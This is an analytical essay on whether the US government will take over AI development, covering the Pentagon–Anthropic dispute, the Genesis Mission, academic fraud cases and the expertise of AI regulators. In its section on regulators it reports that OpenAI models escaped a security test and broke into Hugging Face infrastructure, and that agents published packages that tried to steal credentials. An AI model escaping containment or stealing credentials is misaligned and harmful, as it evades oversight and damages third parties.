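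In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that Anthropic's Claude was a supply-chain risk, and officials ordered it removed from the department's systems within 180 days. OpenAI made a new deal to supply the department after the break with Anthropic, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. In September, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the label under the other statute.

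The appeals court's reasoning gives the government a great deal of power over AI suppliers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without a bad motive, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

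The dispute supports Landau-Taylor's view of the government's aims but not of its methods. Officials wanted military use of AI so much that they punished Anthropic, a supplier, for limiting it. But they drove the company out and turned to a competitor instead of taking over its research or hiring its researchers. Staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that a government laboratory couldn't count on recruiting everyone it wanted.

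His remark about "platitudes" is half right. Amodei said that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, where they helped with operational planning and cyber operations. He didn't object to autonomous weapons in principle, only thought current AI was too unreliable for them, and he had offered to help the department improve it. But Anthropic didn't sign the contract, and it would have if it had only been mouthing platitudes.

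### Federal research money

President Trump's Genesis Mission sounds much more like the programme Landau-Taylor predicted. Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 24 November 2025) called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He told the Department of Energy to bring together its supercomputers, scientific data and national laboratories, and to work with companies and universities.

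Most of the aims are civilian, however. The order lists fields such as manufacturing, biotechnology, nuclear energy and quantum computing. Horwath (2026) reports in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* that two laboratories best known for nuclear weapons are leading 13 projects on subjects including fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. The military will benefit too, since Hegseth told his department to use the mission's computing platform. But the mission mainly applies AI to science and is not an attempt to build AGI for the armed forces.

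The Genesis Mission is also small by the industry's standards. Horwath puts the programme at $5 billion. If the private investment that Hegseth mentioned is at least $200 billion, Genesis is at most 2.5% of it. In October 2026 the department announced twelve larger awards. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, valued them at $159 million in total, or about $13 million each, which is a very small sum for a leading AI company.

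Some of the money may not be new. Trump's order set no budget, and Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has had to deny reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Genesis confirms that the federal government likes to fund technologies it thinks are important, but it is weak evidence for a military takeover.

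### Restrictions on AI companies

The government has also restrained AI companies, sometimes very quickly. In mid-June 2026 it barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Ordinary users lost all access to Fable. According to Fortune (2026), the company restored access about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, using the word differently from AI safety researchers.

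OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement that month. It released a preview of its leading model only to partners the administration had approved one by one (The Next Web, 2026). Earlier in June, Trump had issued an executive order inviting companies to submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release. The order also directs the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War, to develop secret tests of what commercial models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefence, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026).

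Landau-Taylor was right that the military establishment would become involved, but he didn't foresee this arrangement, in which security officials supervise private companies without running their research or stopping it. Officials did temporarily block a leading product on the grounds that it was dangerous, even though the administration boasts of avoiding burdensome regulation. The controls covered who could use the models but didn't stop anyone from training stronger ones.

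A November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). This regulation slows AI development, but only China's. It fits Landau-Taylor's picture of a government that treats AI as a source of national power, although it doesn't fund or direct any American research.

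The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI fits Landau-Taylor's forecast badly so far. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the commission wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The investigation uses the commission's ordinary consumer-protection powers and has no military purpose. But a request for documents is not a penalty, and the investigation could still end without changing how either company works.

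It is too early to count the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as evidence for or against Landau-Taylor's forecast. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) reports that the bill would pause advanced development and outlaw both AI far beyond human ability and systems that show certain warning signs. The bill shows that some politicians who think AI is extremely powerful would rather ban it than build it, but the forecast is about what the government as a whole will do, which two members of Congress can't settle. If the bill gets close to passing, the most revealing detail will be whether it exempts the military.

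### Weak regulators and strong developers

Landau-Taylor's forecast is hard to reconcile with his theory of decay. If American institutions are too incompetent to regulate AI well, they may also be too incompetent to run a military AI programme. His strongest precedents are the Manhattan Project, which ended in 1945, and the Moon landings, which ended in 1972. Both come from a period when he thinks the government worked much better, so they don't show that it could run such a programme now. Burja's best example of decay, the lost recipe for FOGBANK, comes from the nuclear weapons programme.

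The best reply is that paying for research and judging it require different abilities. To fund research, a government needs little more than money and researchers who want it. A regulator has to decide whether a model is safe, often against the word of a company that understands it better. Military buyers also find out fairly soon whether a planning tool is useful, whereas a safety regulator's mistake might stay hidden until a disaster. A programme that wastes half its budget can still make AI more powerful, which is what the advocates fear.

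The Pentagon's recent record supports this reply. Hegseth's plan was its third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). In the plan, he had to repeat a 2021 order that the armed services catalogue their data. Yet the military had been using Claude in its operations since 2024. The department was slow at its own administrative work but much quicker to adopt an outside product.

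The reply works only while companies do the research. Landau-Taylor predicts that the government will take it over, and officials would then have to choose between competing approaches and know when to abandon one. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, funded several ways of enriching uranium because nobody knew which would work, and he relied on some of the world's best scientists to compare the results. Officials without such help might fund the most persuasive contractor. A takeover by a decayed government could therefore slow AI down, which is what the advocates want. Landau-Taylor's forecast would fit his theory better if he expected the government to become a rich and demanding customer rather than take over the research. The events of 2026 also fit that version better.

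Landau-Taylor may also overestimate how much skill it takes to stop something. Pahlka describes officials who protect themselves by demanding too much caution, which suggests that a declining government could be quite good at blocking projects, as it was when utilities wanted to build reactors. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" with Anthropic without a detailed inquiry into every use of Claude. A government can halt a company's work without understanding it, but it may then halt the wrong company.

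Good regulation can suffer from haste as well as from lack of skill. In his memorandum, Hegseth told officials to remove whatever delays testing, certification, contracting and hiring, and he ordered a board to meet monthly with the power to waive any requirement not written into law. His aim is speed, and better testers would make little difference if the department decided not to wait for their results. The NSA, by contrast, now has orders to measure what these models can do. Whether it can do this well depends on the experts it can hire or consult.

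## Academic science as a source of expertise

Governments often turn to universities for technical advice, but Landau-Taylor also distrusts universities. He gave his reasons in *The Academic Culture of Fraud* (2024), a Palladium essay and his fullest account of experts who fail at their work. The essay mentions AI only near the end, where he points out that Yudkowsky, who has no high school diploma, helped inspire companies that made big advances with little help from academics. But his account of how a profession should police its members bears on whether AI regulators could do their job.

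### The Alzheimer's paper

In 2006 the neuroscientist Sylvain Lesné and seven co-authors reported in Nature that a particular type of clump of amyloid-β, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, impaired memory in mice. Many researchers already suspected that the protein was harmful, and the paper seemed to show which form did the harm. Scientists had cited it about 2,300 times by 2022.

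That year Matthew Schrag of Vanderbilt University reported signs that somebody had doctored its images. He was investigating an experimental Alzheimer's drug called simufilam when he found complaints about Lesné's figures on PubPeer, a site where researchers flag problems in published work. According to Alzforum's *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ*56, Accused of Image Manipulation*, he then flagged figures in 20 of Lesné's papers. In the Nature paper, bands that should have shown two different proteins were exact copies. Schrag called his findings "red flags, not final conclusions", as Medical Brief reported, because only the original images could settle the matter. Nature and six other journals had published the suspect papers after peer review, in which other scientists assess a paper before publication.

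Nature took two more years to retract the paper. The *Retraction Note* by Lesné, Koh and colleagues (2024) lists splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool. Six of the co-authors agreed to the retraction, Lesné objected, and one never answered the editors, so Landau-Taylor is slightly wrong that all the co-authors agreed. Karen Ashe, the senior author, still believes the finding and, according to Medical Xpress (2024), chose retraction only after the editors declined to publish a correction.

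The University of Minnesota found no misconduct in the images it reviewed, and when Landau-Taylor wrote his essay, Lesné was still a professor there with federal funding. His resignation took effect in March 2025. By then, the Minnesota Star Tribune's *University of Minnesota Alzheimer's researcher accused of manipulating images resigns* (2025) reported, the university had alerted journals to problems with four more of his papers. Another journal has since retracted a 2011 paper that Lesné wrote with Reed, Hofmeister and colleagues. In the *Retraction notice* (2026), the editor cited an image duplicated from the Nature paper. Nobody has established who altered the images. Landau-Taylor suspects Lesné but says there is no hard proof.

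Landau-Taylor's claim about the damage is much weaker. He says the fraud has probably delayed life-saving medicine for tens of millions of people, and he calls medical fraud on this scale "mass manslaughter". His main evidence is that annual federal funding for research on such clumps rose from almost nothing in 2006 to $287 million in 2021. But Mathias Jucker of the University of Tübingen told Alzforum that he didn't think the field would have developed differently without the paper. Ashe pointed out that drug companies had targeted the form of the protein found in plaques, and that nobody had run a clinical trial of a drug targeting the form she studied. Ashe has a reputation to defend, but anyone can check her point about the trials, and Landau-Taylor doesn't address it.

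Alzforum also reported better evidence for his view of academic culture. Many researchers said they had tried and failed to reproduce the result, and most of them never published the failure. Dennis Selkoe of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston was an exception. He reported in 2008 that he couldn't find the clump in human brain tissue or spinal fluid. Specialists therefore had reason to doubt the result for more than a decade while citations accumulated. This is close to the hidden failure that Burja describes, and most of the people involved had not faked anything.

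### Stanford, Duke and Harvard

Marc Tessier-Lavigne resigned as president of Stanford in 2023, after the student newspaper The Stanford Daily reported on altered images in his papers. An outside panel found that several members of his laboratories appeared to have manipulated data, but did not find that he had done so or known about it. The panel thought reports of fraud in his best-known Alzheimer's paper were probably mistaken, though it criticised the paper's lack of rigour. It also faulted him for failing, on four occasions between 2001 and 2021, to correct mistakes when people raised concerns, according to National Review's *Stanford University President Steps Down over Discovery of 'Manipulation'*. Landau-Taylor wants a trial as public as that of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive who went to prison for fraud. The panel's findings don't support a charge against Tessier-Lavigne,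 but Landau-Taylor can fairly complain that Stanford named no culprit.

Dan Ariely, a psychologist at Duke University, co-wrote a 2012 paper on dishonesty that contained invented data. Data Colada, a blog run by three behavioural scientists, published the evidence in 2021, and all five authors accepted it. Ariely had supplied the data. He says it was already false when he got it from an insurance company, and the company says somebody changed it afterwards. According to Ariely, Duke concluded that he had not knowingly manipulated anything, but Duke wouldn't confirm this. Landau-Taylor finds Ariely's explanation implausible, and it may be, but nobody has proved that he faked the data.

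Harvard treated another author of the same paper, Francesca Gino, very differently. The Data Colada bloggers took their doubts about her work to Harvard privately in 2021. The university investigated and found that she had committed research misconduct "intentionally, knowingly or recklessly", according to the podcast episode *Why Is There So Much Fraud in Academia?*. It suspended her without pay in 2023 and revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies misconduct. Landau-Taylor says he has never found a case where a university seriously punished a clear fraud without extraordinary pressure from outsiders such as journalists or prosecutors. Harvard began its investigation well before the story reached the press, so Gino's case is a strong counterexample.

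The case still reflected poorly on academia. As a doctoral student, Zoe Ziani had doubted one of Gino's papers and got no support from her department. In *A Post Mortem on the Gino Case* (2025), she called fraud "a viable career strategy".

Prosecutors have dropped the case that Landau-Taylor thought might end in prison. In June 2024 a grand jury indicted Hoau-Yan Wang, a professor at the City University of New York who had advised simufilam's developer, Cassava Sciences. Prosecutors accused him of faking data to win $16 million in federal grants. His university had found 14 of 31 allegations credible in 2023, but shortly before the trial it reported that it couldn't prove misconduct, according to the encyclopedia article *Hoau-Yan Wang*. Prosecutors then dismissed the charges permanently in October 2025, "in the interests of justice", as Compliance Week's *DOJ dismisses indictment against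 Cassava advisor amid legal flaws* reported. Landau-Taylor had written that the indictment vindicated the suspicions about simufilam, though it was only an accusation.

### How common is fraud?

Landau-Taylor concludes from such cases that academia suffers from "systematic corruption", and says that more examples are easy to find. But researchers publish millions of papers a year, so even a very low rate of fraud would produce plenty of examples. His sample is also skewed, because he hears about the cases that reach the press and not about universities that quietly sack cheats.

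The one rate he cites comes from a study of European biomedical papers, which found that the share later retracted quadrupled between 2000 and 2021, from about 11 to about 45 per 100,000. That is still less than one in 2,000. But a lot of fraud never leads to a retraction, and retractions can rise just because more people are checking papers.

Other methods give much higher figures. In 2016 Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who later examined Lesné's images, checked 20,621 biomedical papers with two colleagues. About 4% contained improperly duplicated images, and at least half of those looked deliberate. In a Dutch survey published in 2022, which used a technique to hide individual answers, about 8% of researchers admitted to fabricating or falsifying data in the previous three years. James Heathers, who investigates faulty research, estimated in 2024 that one paper in seven was at least partly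 fake, though he combined very different studies and warned that the figure was rough. *Alzheimer's researcher alleged to have doctored images is leaving UMN* (Ingraham, 2025) reports that Bik thinks detected cases are "just the tip of the iceberg".

These rates are alarming, but they don't suggest that most academics are frauds. Landau-Taylor's broader claim is that most honest academics tolerate fraud in their colleagues. The unpublished failures to reproduce Lesné's result fit that claim, but Landau-Taylor's own evidence is mostly about friends of friends who left doctoral programmes in disgust, which can't show how common this tolerance is.

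He also treats psychology's failed replications as a sign that the field is "mostly fake". In the best-known test, published in 2015, researchers repeated 100 psychology studies and got a statistically significant result in 36% of them. But a result can fail to replicate because the original sample was too small, or because the researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. Landau-Taylor says psychologists have hardly changed anything, yet many now publish their study plans before collecting data, which makes selective reporting harder.

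The difference between fraud and weak methods matters to a regulator because someone who fabricates data should lose the job, while an honest researcher with weak methods needs better ones. AI research is easier to check than a study of mice if a sceptic can run the same test on the same model, which outsiders can't do when a company keeps the model to itself.

### The comparison with finance

Landau-Taylor thinks academics could learn from financiers. Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, often come from the industry and later return to it. Critics of this "revolving door" worry that officials will go easy on future employers. Landau-Taylor argues that it gives regulators and bankers a shared idea of what counts as cheating, so both oppose fraudsters. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information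 leads to, if the fines exceed $1 million. Fraudsters the SEC catches often go to prison.

The simufilam affair supports his view. Prosecutors and Wang's university were unsuccessful, but the SEC obtained a $40 million penalty from Cassava in 2024. According to Asianet Newsable, the SEC accused the company of saying that the drug significantly improved patients' cognition without disclosing that the full data showed no measurable improvement in one kind of memory. Cassava neither admitted nor denied the charge.

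Financial enforcement looks less impressive in other cases. The analyst Harry Markopolos began warning the SEC in 2000 that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud, but the agency failed to stop him before his scheme collapsed in 2008. Bankman-Fried's exchange fell because a journalist raised doubts and customers rushed to withdraw their money. In June 2026, prosecutors dropped a $300 million fraud indictment against a former hedge-fund executive, though two other men had pleaded guilty in the affair, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Drops $300 Million Fraud Case That Spotlighted Brian Kahn* (2026).

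Landau-Taylor also overlooks an existing bounty for exposing scientific fraud. He suggests paying people who expose a fraudster 10% of the fraudster's federal grant. Under the False Claims Act, whistleblowers can already sue over fraudulent grants and usually receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In 2019 Duke paid $112.5 million to settle such a case over falsified research data, and the former employee who brought it received $33.75 million. Academic fraud has continued anyway, so a bounty is evidently not enough by itself.

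Even so, the comparison weakens Landau-Taylor's case against regulating AI. He thinks American financial regulation works passably despite what he considers a long national decline. By his own account, then, a regulator can do a decent job in a declining country if its staff know the field and it punishes violations. But AI would be harder to police than finance. The SEC can act after investors lose money and complain, whereas an AI regulator might have to stop a model before it has hurt anyone.

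### Can AI regulators get the expertise?

In his 2025 essay on AI, Landau-Taylor recommends repairing institutions instead of buying time. He wants officials who understand the fields they regulate, universities without "rampant fraud and quackery", and technology companies led by engineers who know how their products work. He thinks any of these improvements would help if AGI came soon and would be worth the effort even if it never came.

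AI companies already meet Landau-Taylor's standard for leadership fairly well. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both worked as researchers. AI safety advocates worry about those companies anyway, because a leader who understands the technology can still feel forced to race. Cleaning up universities would also help less with AI than with medicine, since much of the knowledge about the strongest models is inside the companies. A regulator would have to recruit from those companies, through the sort of revolving door that Landau-Taylor defends in finance.

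Britain has done this. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has more than 100 technical staff, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the institute reported that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. This took them ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. But the institute can't compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release, so it supplies the expertise in Landau-Taylor's formula but not the punishment.

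The smaller American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also produced results. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the centre's staff had found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which was already on sale. An attacker could have combined them with another weakness to take control of the computer the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within a business day. A thoroughly decayed institution couldn't have found flaws that the developer had missed.

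The European Union's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and policy specialists, and it can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But it depends on what companies tell it. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office, but did not report an earlier incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

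LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* traces part of the problem to the law's definition of a serious incident. The definition covers deaths, property damage and disruption of critical infrastructure, but doesn't clearly cover a cyberattack by a model. The European Commission says it does cover serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Commission's reading doesn't bind the courts, and better engineers at the AI Office couldn't fix the law's wording.

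California's rules are weaker. Under SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced AI, developers must report a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) only if somebody dies or gets hurt. The report needs little more than a date, a reason and a short description. LawAI wants the state's emergency office to be able to demand records and hire outside experts to examine the systems involved. The Federation of American Scientists says most states would struggle to use even the powers they have because they lack AI expertise.

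Some of the expertise doesn't exist yet. According to *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024), some rules depend on technical methods that nobody has developed. If no one knows how to show that a model is safe, hiring the best people won't make a safety certificate reliable.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell a regulator what its own tests miss. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to manage the most serious risks, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The European Union's general whistleblower protection law has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

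A bill in the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Many existing protections apply only to people who report a breach of the law, which is little use when few laws cover AI. The bill would also protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to the public from an AI system. If the Labor Department didn't decide a retaliation complaint within 180 days, the employee could take it to federal court. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* recommends the bill because this would prevent a hostile administration from stalling a complaint indefinitely.

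All of this protects whistleblowers without paying them as the SEC does. Copying the SEC's awards of 10% to 30% into SB 53 wouldn't change much. The law's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower would get $100,000 to $300,000, which is less than many researchers at leading AI companies earn in a year. The European fines are large enough to make a difference. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could owe $300 million, and the whistleblower's share would be $30 million to $90 million.

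### Competence or willingness?

Pahlka shares Landau-Taylor's low opinion of government performance but is more hopeful about repairing it. She wants Congress to ask what obstacles stop an agency from doing its job and remove them, instead of adding more orders. In ChinaTalk's interview *Jen Pahlka*, she gives the example of New Jersey's unemployment insurance, which has 7,119 pages of active regulations. She thinks officials in Eisenhower's time did better because they kept simplifying their procedures. Landau-Taylor also admires that administration, but Pahlka describes a habit that today's officials could take up again.

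Her best evidence is a pair of federal projects from 2024. The Internal Revenue Service built a free tax-filing tool with its own team, and 90% of the users it surveyed rated the experience excellent or above average. The Department of Education relied on traditional contracts for its new student-aid form and lost track of 70,000 emails from applicants' families. National decline can't explain the difference, since both agencies were part of the same government in the same year. But the Trump administration cancelled the tax tool in 2025, even though the agency had become competent at the task.

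Some AI safety advocates think the usual obstacle to good AI rules is unwillingness to adopt them. They cite SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to prepare safety plans and submit to audits. They consider it competently written, and the legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. One reply is that people resist regulation partly because they expect the government to botch it, so a more competent government would win more support for it.

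The evidence from California suggests that willingness mattered more at the drafting stage, since legislators there had already written a stronger bill before they settled for SB 53. But even a well-drafted law needs people to enforce it, and Landau-Taylor's objection applies to enforcement. The two problems are also linked, because politicians who don't want an agency to find anything can refuse to pay for testers. Pahlka herself says the "binding constraint" on reform is the political system.

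*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026) proposes a much narrower repair than Landau-Taylor's. It recommends avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate AI competently, in case it needs to. This plan doesn't require honest universities or a better Congress, and Britain assembled its testing team within about two years. Keeping such a team may be harder. Congress created a body of technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995.
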